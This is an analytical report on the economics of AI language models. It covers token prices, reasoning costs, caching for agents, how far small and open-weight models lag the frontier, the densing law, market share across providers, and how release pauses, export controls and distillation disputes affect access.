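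Bills can also rise because the same text now contains more tokens. According to the *Claude Fable 5 API Pricing Calculator*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later models split the same text into roughly 30% more tokens than their predecessors. The price per token stayed the same with Opus 4.7, so a page of text became about 30% more expensive. If Opus 5.5 splits text in the same way, a page still costs about 4% more than it did with Opus 4.6, despite the 20% cut in price per token.

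For agents, the price of rereading text can matter more than either headline price. An agent usually rereads the record of its work at each step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, a 10-step job reads 55,000 tokens, while a 100-step job reads about 5 million. At Fable 5.1's full input price, the input for the 100-step job would cost about $50. But providers store text a model has already processed and charge less when the model reads it again. Anthropic usually charges 10% of the input price for stored text, but only 2.5% for Fable 5.1. At that rate, the input for the 100-step job costs about $2.50, including the fee for storing new text.

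GPT-6.2 Astra's price for stored text is 40 cents per million tokens, down from $1 for GPT-6 Astra. An agent that reads 10 million stored tokens and writes 100,000 new ones would cost about $8 instead of $15, ignoring new input. That is a 47% saving, though the headline prices fell by only 20%.

Users can also change how long a model reasons. eesel's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (2026) calls this effort setting, not the choice of model, the main influence on the bill. eesel sells a fixed-price alternative, so it has an interest in making such bills look unpredictable, but ten times as much output does cost ten times as much at any list price.

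Newer models may need fewer tokens. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says the next versions give better results with even less output. Buyers can check such claims with a break-even calculation. CloudZero (2026) notes that GPT-6 Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol did at its promotional price, so GPT-6 Astra saves money only if it uses less than 40% as many tokens per finished task as GPT-5.6 Sol.

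### Does better AI always need more computing power per use?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer reasoning. Users then have to pay for that reasoning every time. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), he compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that he assumed was its starting point. ("Inference" means running a trained model.) He used the trend between the newer model's scores and its token use to estimate how well it would have done with only as many tokens as the older one:

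| Test | Total gain, in percentage points | Gain with the same number of tokens | Gain from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems from the MATH benchmark | 34 | 6 | 28 |
| GPQA Diamond | 24 | 9 | 15 |
| Competition mathematics | 49 | 4 | 45 |

Longer reasoning produced 63% to 92% of the gain, but used 10 to 30 times as many tokens.

Ord then asked whether developers could avoid this cost by doing more reinforcement learning. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he estimated the gains from OpenAI's published charts for o1. Using 100 times as much computing power per answer raised a mathematics score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so matching the larger gain would take 10,000 times as much. Once reinforcement learning uses as much computing power as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the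 whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. Ord therefore expects most further gains of this kind to come from using far more reasoning tokens.

Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI replied in February 2026. He agrees that hard tasks often need more steps and that the first users pay heavily for them, but he doubts that the costs stay high. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini needed around 43 million output tokens in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell roughly threefold in eight months.

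Denain imagines an AI that becomes able to do a complex piece of software work at a price of $50,000. If the price falls tenfold a year, the same work costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. He also thinks Ord's 10,000-fold figure is based on little evidence. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axis of its charts, and better training methods can make the curve much steeper. In one set of experiments, a newer method had more than twice the slope of an older one, though the experiments used far less computing power than o1 or o3.

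The two positions are more compatible than they look. Ord is mainly describing the cost of a new ability when it first appears, and Denain the cost of the same ability later. What matters for a forecast is how long the wait is between them. If an ability costs k times what a buyer will pay at launch, and its price falls F-fold a year, then

wait in years = ln k / ln F

An ability that starts ten times too expensive becomes affordable in one year if prices fall tenfold a year, and in 1.4 years if they fall fivefold a year. If its price follows the faster early decline that Roodman and Bye found for new abilities, it becomes affordable in about seven months.

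If the wait before new abilities become affordable is constant, affordable abilities lag the frontier but advance at the same pace. The wait grows if each new ability starts out more expensive relative to human labour than the last. If that relative starting cost, k, triples every year and prices fall tenfold a year, the wait lengthens by almost six months a year, and affordable abilities advance at about two thirds of the frontier's pace.

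Ord's evidence that k is rising comes from *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025). Using a METR chart of time horizon against spending, he divided spending by horizon to get the cost of each hour of work, counted in the hours a person would need. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, which matched the price of a human engineer. o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

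These figures are probably too high. Ord warns that METR seems to have estimated the OpenAI models' costs from o1's prices. His method may also overstate the hourly cost of a typical two-hour task. He divides the budget needed to reach a two-hour time horizon by two, but a time horizon depends on results for tasks of many lengths, so that budget may have to cover successes on much longer tasks. His finding that better models cost more per hour rests on only a few models, and he did not plot hourly cost against release date. There is good evidence that new abilities take time to become affordable, but not that the wait is steadily getting longer.

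### Two buyers, and a limited supply

Suppose two firms each spend $1,000 a month on AI and keep doing the same number of tasks. One always uses the best model, and its costs rise threefold a year, the low end of Gundlach and colleagues' range. The other has fixed needs and switches whenever a cheaper model meets them, so its costs fall fivefold a year:

| Buyer | Today | After one year | After two years |
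|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses the best model | $1,000 | $3,000 | $9,000 |
| Has fixed needs | $1,000 | $200 | $40 |

The first firm gets better results for its money, so its higher bill isn't necessarily a loss. It could slow the increase by sending easy jobs to cheaper models. The second firm's bill may rise too if lower prices lead it to use AI more. If its cost per task fell fivefold and the number of tasks rose tenfold, its spending would double.

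Threefold a year may be too high for 2026, when developers were trying to reduce token use and then cut their top prices. Gartner (2026) predicts that the inference cost of an agentic workflow, a job in which AI carries out a series of steps, will rise more than fivefold through 2028. Spread over two years, a fivefold rise would be about 2.2-fold a year. At least one large adviser to businesses therefore does not expect bills to fall with token prices.

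A shortage of computing power could also keep bills high. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open-weight models. A shortage would therefore hurt buyers of the newest abilities most. Money may also become a constraint. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that capital spending by the largest data-centre companies was on course to exceed their incoming cash by the end of the year. But its August case study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in computing power.

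Tunguz thinks companies cut prices when cash is plentiful and raise them when money is tight and they need wider margins, which would explain the price rises up to May 2026. The price history only partly fits this explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic each charged 20% less for their new top models in November, and larger models or new tiers could also account for the earlier increases. But if computing power runs short, better chips and algorithms could keep lowering providers' costs without lowering prices, because customers would be competing for the same limited capacity.

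## How do small and specialised models change the path?

Buyers with fixed needs save money by switching to cheaper models, which are usually smaller. On the ECI, a model that fits on one gaming graphics card scores about as well as the best models did a year earlier. A large developer's low-cost tier can catch up in about five months. After a jump at the frontier, the price of that level of capability therefore tends to fall some months later. How much of the frontier model's ability carries over is less certain, because small models often do better on benchmarks than on other tasks.

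### How a small model catches up

Training a small model on a stronger model's output, known as distillation, can improve it a great deal. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5 32B, a model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, on worked solutions from its own much larger R1. In scores that Epoch AI collected, DeepSeek's version got 62% on the GPQA Diamond science exam, compared with 47% for Alibaba's. University researchers reached about 60% by training the same Qwen model on only 1,000 worked solutions.

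More and better training data also helps. Meta trained the first Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion carefully cleaned tokens. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) attributes most of the progress of small models to such changes. Training a small model on this much data costs more than the Chinchilla rule recommends, but the developer pays for it once and saves on every use.

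A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion at a time, so it needs roughly a tenth as much arithmetic per token as Google's Gemma 4 31B, which uses all 31 billion. The Qwen model still needs enough memory for all 35 billion, and its quality is somewhat low for its size. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Qwen3.5 27B, which uses all its parameters, 42 points on its Intelligence Index. A Qwen3.5 model that has 122 billion parameters and uses 10 billion at a time also scored 42, and one that has 35 billion and uses 3 billion scored 37.

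Storing a model's parameters at lower precision, in 4 bits each instead of 16, cuts the memory they take by almost three quarters, usually with a small loss of quality. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost under $2,500 in 2025, has 29.8 GiB of memory (a GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte). Epoch AI sets aside 6.6 GiB of this for the model's working record of the text and 2 GiB for other software. The rest can hold about 40 billion parameters at 4 bits, or about 11 billion at 16. If a reasoning model writes 20,000 tokens, the working record can grow to 15 GiB, which lowers the 4-bit limit to about 25 billion parameters unless the model stores the record more compactly.

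Developers can fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on examples of one kind of work. The tuned model may then match a larger one at that work while remaining worse at everything else.

### How long the lag is

These pairs of models have nearly the same ECI score in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| Small model | ECI | Earlier frontier model | ECI | Lag |
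|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, April 2026 | 142.4 (139.1–144.2) | o1, December 2024 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) | 15.5 months |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, April 2026 | 145.0 (142.1–148.1) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 144.6 (142.6–147.3) | 12.5 months |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, July 2026 | 156.2 (153.8–158.6) | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 156.2 (153.7–159.7) | 5 months |

Gemma and Qwen fit on one gaming graphics card when their weights are stored at 4 bits. Luna is OpenAI's low-cost tier, but OpenAI does not publish its size, so it may not be a small model.

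The frontier gains a point about every 26 days, so a few points of uncertainty in a model's score mean several months of uncertainty in its lag. Measured against Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models, the small models' score intervals give lags of 13 to 17 months for Gemma, 10 to 15 for Qwen and 4 to 8 for Luna. The Gemma pair also overstates the wait, because an earlier 35-billion-parameter Qwen model had already scored 144.0 in February. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records a change to the index's statistical method on 4 November, so current scores may differ slightly.

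In August 2025, Epoch AI found a shorter lag for models that fit on a single gaming graphics card. It fitted one trend line to the best of these models and another to frontier models, then measured the average gap between the lines in months. The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, a little over 7 months on each of two exams, and 12.4 months on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

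The lag may have grown since. In Epoch AI's ECI data, the best model that fits on one card was about 3 months behind in December 2024, 11 in August 2025 and 12.5 in April 2026. The evidence is weak because the data leave out many small models and the August 2025 model's score has an interval 12 points wide. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag of the best open-weight models of any size at four months in early 2026, so fitting on one card adds about eight months to the lag.

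Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best model that runs on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory. In the 24 months to May 2026, the best score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 to 47 without requiring a new laptop. The frontier was then at about 57. Hugging Face describes the rise as a doubling every 10.7 months, though a doubled score does not mean doubled ability.

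### Why benchmarks can flatter small models

Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the models may lag further behind the frontier in real use than their scores suggest. For example, Microsoft's Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, scored 57.5% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024, above the 54% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024. But its LMArena rating, which is based on people's votes, was 1,258, below the 1,275 of the GPT-4 version from June 2023. Phi-4 was therefore at most six months behind the frontier on GPQA Diamond but at least eighteen months behind on LMArena.

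Votes can be misleading too. Gemma 3 27B scored only 43% on the exam but had a rating of 1,363, higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Developers can train a model to write answers that people like, just as they can train one to do well on exams.

Private tests are harder to train for. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares open-weight models with the best closed models on 17 benchmarks. The open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. These figures cover open-weight models of all sizes, but they suggest that public tests can underestimate the lag by several months.

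A small model may also need more tokens to get the same score, so it is not always cheaper to use. Qwen3.5 27B used 98 million output tokens to complete the Artificial Analysis index, while the much larger DeepSeek V3.2 got the same score with 61 million (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Gemma 4 31B used only 39 million but scored 3 points lower.

### The densing law

Xiao and colleagues measured how much capability developers get from each parameter. They define a model's capability density as

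density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. Density is the effective count divided by the actual count, so a 4-billion-parameter model that performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

To find a model's effective number of parameters, Xiao and colleagues trained reference models with 5 million to 800 million parameters and fitted a curve linking size to loss on correct answers. These models did no better than guessing on most tests, so the researchers used other, better-trained models to fit a second curve linking loss to test scores. They could then work backwards from any model's score to a loss, and from that loss to an effective number of parameters.

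They applied this to 29 open-weight models and five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density rose from below 0.1 for the first Llama, in February 2023, to about 3 in 2024. It followed the line

ln(highest density) = 0.0073t + B

where t is time in days and B is a constant. Density therefore doubled about every 95 days. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* gives the result of the later journal version, a doubling every 3.5 months across 51 models up to April 2025. At that pace, the size needed for a given score falls about 11-fold a year. Matching a model ten times too large for a gaming card would take just under a year, roughly the lag in the ECI data.

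The measurement relies on a long extrapolation. A density of 3 means that a 9-billion-parameter model performs like a 27-billion-parameter reference model, which is more than 30 times the size of the largest one Xiao and colleagues trained. They also acknowledge that some developers may have trained on test questions. Shrinking a model does not automatically raise its density. Xiao and colleagues compared several models with the larger ones they were made from, by distillation or by removing parameters, and only Gemma 2 9B was denser than its original. They suspect that the others were trained too little.

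The densing law also seems not to hold for memorised facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, argues that better training can pack reasoning into fewer parameters, but that a model has to store a fact such as a founding date explicitly. Earlier research suggests that a network can store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Li wrote 1,400 questions, from common knowledge to very obscure facts, and found that accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of a model's size. Among 100 open-weight models with known release dates, accuracy at a given size improved by only 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The densing law implies an improvement of 1.29 points a month.

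Li calls this a falsification of the law. But Xiao and colleagues didn't test obscure facts, so both findings can be true. A small model that matches o1 on the ECI probably stores fewer facts than o1. A search tool can supply many of the missing facts, but this uses extra tokens. Li also found that the knowledge stored in mixture-of-experts models depends more on total parameters than on active ones, which gives these models an advantage here.

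### The cheap tiers of autumn 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Luna on 9 July 2026. Three weeks later it cut the price by about 80%, to 20 cents per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). In September it released GPT-6 Luna, which scored higher on benchmarks and cost 10 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens, as Franzen (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*. The output price of this tier fell about twelvefold in eleven weeks. OpenAI attributes the lower prices to improvements in how it builds and serves its models. Axios also reports that cheap Chinese open-weight models had put pressure on OpenAI to justify its prices.

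The middle tier followed when OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol. *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes a model that nearly matches GPT-6 Astra, released only in September, at agentic coding, computer use and professional work for a fifth of its standard token prices. Stored input costs 10 cents per million tokens with Sol, a tenth of Astra's price. The job with 10 million stored tokens and 100,000 new ones that costs about $15 with Astra would cost about $2 with Sol, if both models used the same number of tokens.

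### Specialists or generalists?

In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) argue that small models suit most of the work agents do. The paper comes from Nvidia, which sells hardware for models of every size. An agent makes many narrow, repetitive calls to a model, such as to choose a tool or fill in a form, and rarely needs the model's full range of abilities. Belcak and colleagues estimate that running a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less than running one with 70 to 175 billion parameters. They recommend that firms record an agent's calls, group them by task, and fine-tune a small model for each group.

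"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" estimates that small models could handle 40% to 70% of the calls to large models in three open-source agents. The paper includes no test in which small models replaced the large ones, so the estimate is an informed guess.

One objection to fine-tuning a specialised model is that the next cheap general model may do the same job equally well. Suppose a firm spends $20,000 on fine-tuning and testing a model that saves it $5,000 a month. The firm breaks even after four months, so if a general model of the same quality and price arrives after five, the firm has gained only $5,000. Luna's two price cuts in eleven weeks show how quickly such savings can shrink. Fine-tuning makes more sense when the task depends on private data that no general model has seen, or when the firm can repeat it cheaply on each new model.

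Specialising can also make a model worse at other things. Epoch AI's data include general and programming versions of Qwen2.5 in two sizes, allowing a fairly well-controlled comparison. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, the 32-billion-parameter programming model scored 64%, against 70% for the general one. At 14 billion parameters, the programming model scored 56% and the general one 64%. This matters little if the model is used only for code, but an agent that also has to interpret customer complaints might perform worse.

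The other objection is that errors compound over long tasks. Suppose a small model gets 98% of steps right and a large one 99.5%, and a single error ruins the job. The small model then completes 90% of 5-step jobs and the large one 98%, but for 50-step jobs the rates fall to 36% and 78%. If a step costs 10 cents with the small model and $2 with the large one, the small model still uses less money on tokens per finished 50-step job, about $14 against $128. But someone has to check every attempt, and the small model needs more attempts. Once checking costs more than about $79 per attempt, the large model is cheaper overall. In practice, agents can correct some of their own mistakes, which helps both models but probably the stronger one more.

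### Sending each call to the right model

A firm doesn't have to choose one model for everything. Routing means sending easy calls to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. If 80% of calls cost 10 cents and 20% cost $2, the average is

0.8 × $0.10 + 0.2 × $2 = $0.48

This is 76% less than sending every call to the large model. Failures add to the cost. In the following table the firm repeats every failure it notices on the large model, which always succeeds, and each failure it misses costs $50 to put right later:

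| How the firm handles its calls | Average cost per call |
|---|---|
| All calls go to the large model | $2.00 |
| 80% go to the small model, which never fails | $0.48 |
| The small model fails on 10% of its calls, and the firm notices every failure | $0.64 |
| It fails on 30%, and the firm notices every failure | $0.96 |
| It fails on 10%, and the firm misses one failure in five | $1.41 |
| It fails on 10%, and the firm misses two failures in five | $2.18 |

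If the firm notices every failure at no cost, routing saves money unless the small model fails on more than 95% of its calls. Missed failures are much more expensive. Routing therefore works best where a program can check the result, as with code that has to pass tests.

The large model accounts for 40 of the 48 cents. If the small model's price fell fivefold, the average would drop only to about 42 cents. If a better small model could take 90% of the calls at the old price, the average would drop to 29 cents. Once the easy calls are cheap, the bill depends more on how soon small models can handle the harder calls than on further cuts in small-model prices.

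### From a jump in quality to a fall in price

The lag gives forecasters some notice of these changes. OpenAI's o1 scored 6 points more than o1-mini had three months earlier. That level of performance then reached cheaper models in stages:

| Kind of model | First in Epoch AI's data to match o1 | Months after o1 |
|---|---|---|
| A provider's smaller, cheaper model | o4-mini, April 2025 | 4 |
| An open-weight model of any size | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, July 2025 | 7 |
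| A model that fits on one gaming card | Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, February 2026 | 14 |

Each stage gave buyers a new, cheaper way to get o1-level performance. Releases like these help make constant-quality prices fall in steps, and the yearly rate from Gundlach and colleagues is an average over those steps.

If small models stay a fixed number of months behind the frontier, the gap in quality widens when the frontier speeds up. When the frontier gained 6 points a year, a model one year behind was 6 points worse. At 14 points a year, it is 14 points worse, even though small models are also improving faster than before. If the frontier accelerates again, buyers of small models will fall further behind the best models even as the ones they buy improve every year.

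Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 on the ECI in June 2026. If the lags for Luna and Qwen hold, a low-cost tier should match that score between October 2026 and February 2027, and a model that fits on one gaming card should match it between April and September 2027. Both will probably take longer to match Fable 5 on work that depends on obscure knowledge or on many steps in a row without an error.

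## Does a divided market make cost and quality harder to forecast?

Market fragmentation, the split of demand among many suppliers, price tiers, licences and jurisdictions, makes the market's best quality and lowest price easier to forecast because they depend less on any one company. But the dates by which cheap models should match Claude Fable 5 apply to buyers who can choose freely among those models, and many can't. A buyer who can use only part of the market may be more than a year behind the market-wide trend.

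These were the best models for five kinds of buyer on 25 April 2026, using September's ECI scores from Epoch AI. The last column is the time since the frontier passed each score:

| What the buyer will use | Best model | ECI | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0 |
| Only Anthropic's models | Claude Opus 4.7 | 155.9 | 2.6 |
| Only Google's models | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 4.4 |
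| Only open-weight models | Kimi K2.6 | 151.0 | 5.2 |
| Only open-weight models from outside China | Gemma 4 31B | 142.4 | 16 |

Each lag could be off by a couple of months. Even so, a company that had to run models on its own computers and would not use Chinese models was over a year behind a company with neither restriction.

### Smaller steps at the frontier

Thirteen reasoning models set an ECI record between September 2024 and June 2026. OpenAI made ten of them, Google two and Anthropic one. Google's two models each came out a few weeks before a record-setting OpenAI model, so the frontier rose in two roughly equal steps instead of one. Without Google, it would have jumped 4.4 points when OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and 4.8 points with GPT-5.2 Pro that December.

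Frontier releases have also become more frequent. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts the average interval at 213 days up to 2024, 120 days in the early period of reasoning models, and 51 days since AI agents became reliable. At 14 ECI points a year, releases 213 days apart would each add about 8 points, and releases 51 days apart would each add about 2.

A buyer who follows one supplier can still see large jumps. In Epoch AI's data, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 133.0 in April 2025, and the next Meta model, Muse Spark, scored 152.6 a year later. That gain equals about 17 months of progress at the frontier, although the frontier did not move on the day Muse Spark was released. According to Epoch AI, Muse Spark was available only through Meta's own service, so companies that ran the open-weight Llama models on their own machines got none of the improvement.

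### Many sellers, uneven prices

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies competition between sellers, mainly using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one account. During 2025, the number of models on OpenRouter rose from 253 to 651, and the number of companies running them for customers from 27 to 90. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones with the same benchmark results.

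The new sellers compete mostly over open-weight models, because the developer of a closed model decides who may sell it. Weighted by use, open-weight prices changed in 10.5% of weeks, or about once every ten weeks, and closed prices changed in 0.9%, or about once every two years. Developers of closed models usually charge the same for a new version as for the last, so their customers tend to get better quality at the same price, while users of open-weight models see prices change.

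Despite competition, models with similar benchmark scores can differ in price by a factor of up to 100. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when a seller of an open-weight model cuts its price by 10%, its usage rises by only slightly more than 10% in the short run, even when other sellers offer the same model. If buyers saw the sellers as interchangeable, the cheapest would take nearly all the business. But sellers also differ in speed, reliability and how they handle customers' data. The lowest price can therefore fall quickly while most buyers still pay more.

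The average price buyers pay has been hard to predict from past prices. On OpenRouter it stayed roughly flat in 2025, at about $1 per million input tokens, because users moved to better models as each level of capability got cheaper. Between early January and late November 2026, the average across all paid tokens fell from 88 cents to 14 cents, according to *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a summary of OpenRouter's annual report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. A January forecast that the price would stay flat would have been about six times too high by late November.

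The figures for the two years are not perfectly comparable because the 2025 figure leaves out discounts for stored input. OpenRouter attributes 33% of the 2026 decline to greater use of stored input, 28% to users switching to cheaper open-weight models, and 16% to a larger share of input tokens, which cost less than output. Most of the decline therefore came from changes in what people bought and how they used it. Total spending still rose 8.4-fold because paid tokens rose 52-fold.

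### A separate trend for each price tier?

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, a March 2026 paper, estimates price trends separately for cheap, mid-priced and expensive models. It uses 62 list prices from 2020 to 2026 and fits the curve

P = P₀e^(−λt)

to the 60 that fall into a tier. P is the price of input tokens, P₀ the starting price, and t the time in years. The half-life, the time in which the price halves, is ln 2 / λ.

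| Tier | Price per million input tokens | Prices in the sample | Half-life | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Below $0.50 | 23 | 1.10 years | 47% |
| Mid-tier | $0.50 to $5 | 25 | 1.55 years | 36% |
| Flagship | Above $5 | 12 | 3.59 years | 18% |

The flagship half-life is close to meaningless because the curve explains only 3% of the variation in flagship prices. The fit is not much better in the economy tier (19%) or the mid-tier (31%).

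A bigger problem is that the paper defines its tiers by price range. When a $10 model drops to $2, it should leave the flagship tier, so the flagship trend misses most of the fall. The paper also applies its ranges inconsistently. It lists GPT-4 as a flagship but illustrates the mid-tier with GPT-4 at $30 in March 2023, followed by successors at $10, $5 and, in April 2025, $2. Prices in that sequence halve about every six months, almost three times as fast as the paper's mid-tier half-life implies. The data also leave out output prices and discounts, and the curves don't adjust for quality.

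These half-lives therefore should not replace the constant-quality rates, which are mostly much faster. The more useful result is that flagship prices follow no clear trend, which is consistent with how they rose and fell in 2025 and 2026. Like Roodman and Bye, the paper cites the premium that the first company with a new ability can charge. OpenAI's o1 cost $15 per million input tokens when DeepSeek released R1 at 55 cents. So a forecast of flagship prices depends on when a rival will appear, which a half-life does not measure.

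### Three ways to count market share

Chinese developers lead in market share measured by tokens, but American developers do better on spending. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th* reports that Chinese models led OpenRouter for the 30th week running in the week to 22 November 2026, when six of them processed 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens. EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Google overtook Anthropic in spending on 30 November, for the first time that year.

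Counting business customers gives a different result. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports that 34.4% of companies using the expense-management firm Ramp paid Anthropic in April 2026, and 32.3% paid OpenAI. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* finds no visible loss of business customers to Chinese models and suggests this is why the big American developers had not cut prices broadly.

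OpenRouter's figures need particular caution. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimate that the platform handles just under 1% of the market for running models. Its users have also chosen a service that makes switching easy. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that agents, which reread the same material many times, sent 79% of the platform's tokens in November 2026, up from 19% a year earlier. They accounted for only 54% of spending. A model can therefore have a large share of tokens because it is popular for cheap, repetitive work. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026).

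Shares also change quickly. The ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had about 60% of its usage, up from 30% in September. None of them existed in February. Most companies use fewer models than this suggests. In Demirer and colleagues' data from Microsoft's cloud service, at least half of firms used a single model in any given month, and most of the others put over 90% of their usage through one. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* adds that new models rarely draw their users from rival developers. A typical company may therefore forecast better from its own supplier's next release than from releases across the market.

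### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI's data for January to May 2026 support a lag of four to seven months between open-weight and frontier models, depending on the measure. Epoch AI's four-month figure comes from a generous test. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest frontier model that the open-weight model outscored in at least 5% of resampled datasets. When the open-weight model had to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 ECI points, which is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

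Tests of particular skills mostly show open models lagging closed ones by an amount near the upper end of the range. Epoch AI found lags of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. The UK's AI Security Institute put the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). A buyer who needs to be confident that an open model will match a closed one should allow at least six months, and longer if private benchmarks are the better guide.

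Cloutier and colleagues argue that the gap moves in cycles. A leading developer finds a new approach and pulls ahead, and then the others work out what it did. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first model of the reasoning period. They took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2, the two early leaders in agentic work. The researchers conclude that the catch-up time halves with each period.

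Three periods, with boundaries chosen afterwards, are weak evidence for a law that the lag halves from one period to the next. The lag here is also only the time taken to match the first model of a period, and the best models keep improving during that time. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, which does not fit a steadily shrinking lag.

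A single release can change the lag by months. When the open-weight model GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, it was about seven months behind the frontier on the ECI. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out a month later and was about four and a half months behind. Cloutier and colleagues report that Kimi K3 may beat Claude Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work.

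### When access changes and research does not

The public frontier also depends on when developers release what they have built. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would make the wait until Fable's release 114 days. Cutting the delay from 218 days to 114 would bring a model's release forward by over three months. At the recent pace of progress, that would raise the public frontier by about 4 ECI points, even if research were no faster.

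Some models never reach ordinary customers, and others, such as Mythos Preview, go to selected customers first. Epoch AI warns that it may underestimate how far open-weight models lag because it can't score models that developers keep to themselves.

Governments can also force a company to withdraw a model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare. Claude Fable 5 had come out three days before the withdrawal. If it was one of the two, the best score available to the public fell by only 0.8 points, to that of GPT-5.5 Pro. For a customer limited to Anthropic's models, the best score would have fallen by 4.8 points, to that of Claude Opus 4.8, a loss of about four months of progress. Charts of the frontier don't show these drops, because a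 record score stays on them even when people can no longer use the model.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would pause general releases of new frontier models. The pause has no end date and will last until Anthropic has better filters against misuse. If it lasts six months and Anthropic's models keep improving at 14 points a year, customers would see no progress for half a year, then a gain of 7 points in a day. Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, so research may slow down a little too.

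### The dispute over distillation

Restrictions on access could also slow the companies that learn from frontier models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web.

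Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use when the aim is to build a competitor. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

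The technical evidence falls between these accounts. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, while about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model. It guesses that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar capabilities with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. The developer still needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to get strong reasoning across many kinds of task. Rivals can also imitate by hiring researchers and reading published work, and several companies built reasoning models within months of o1.

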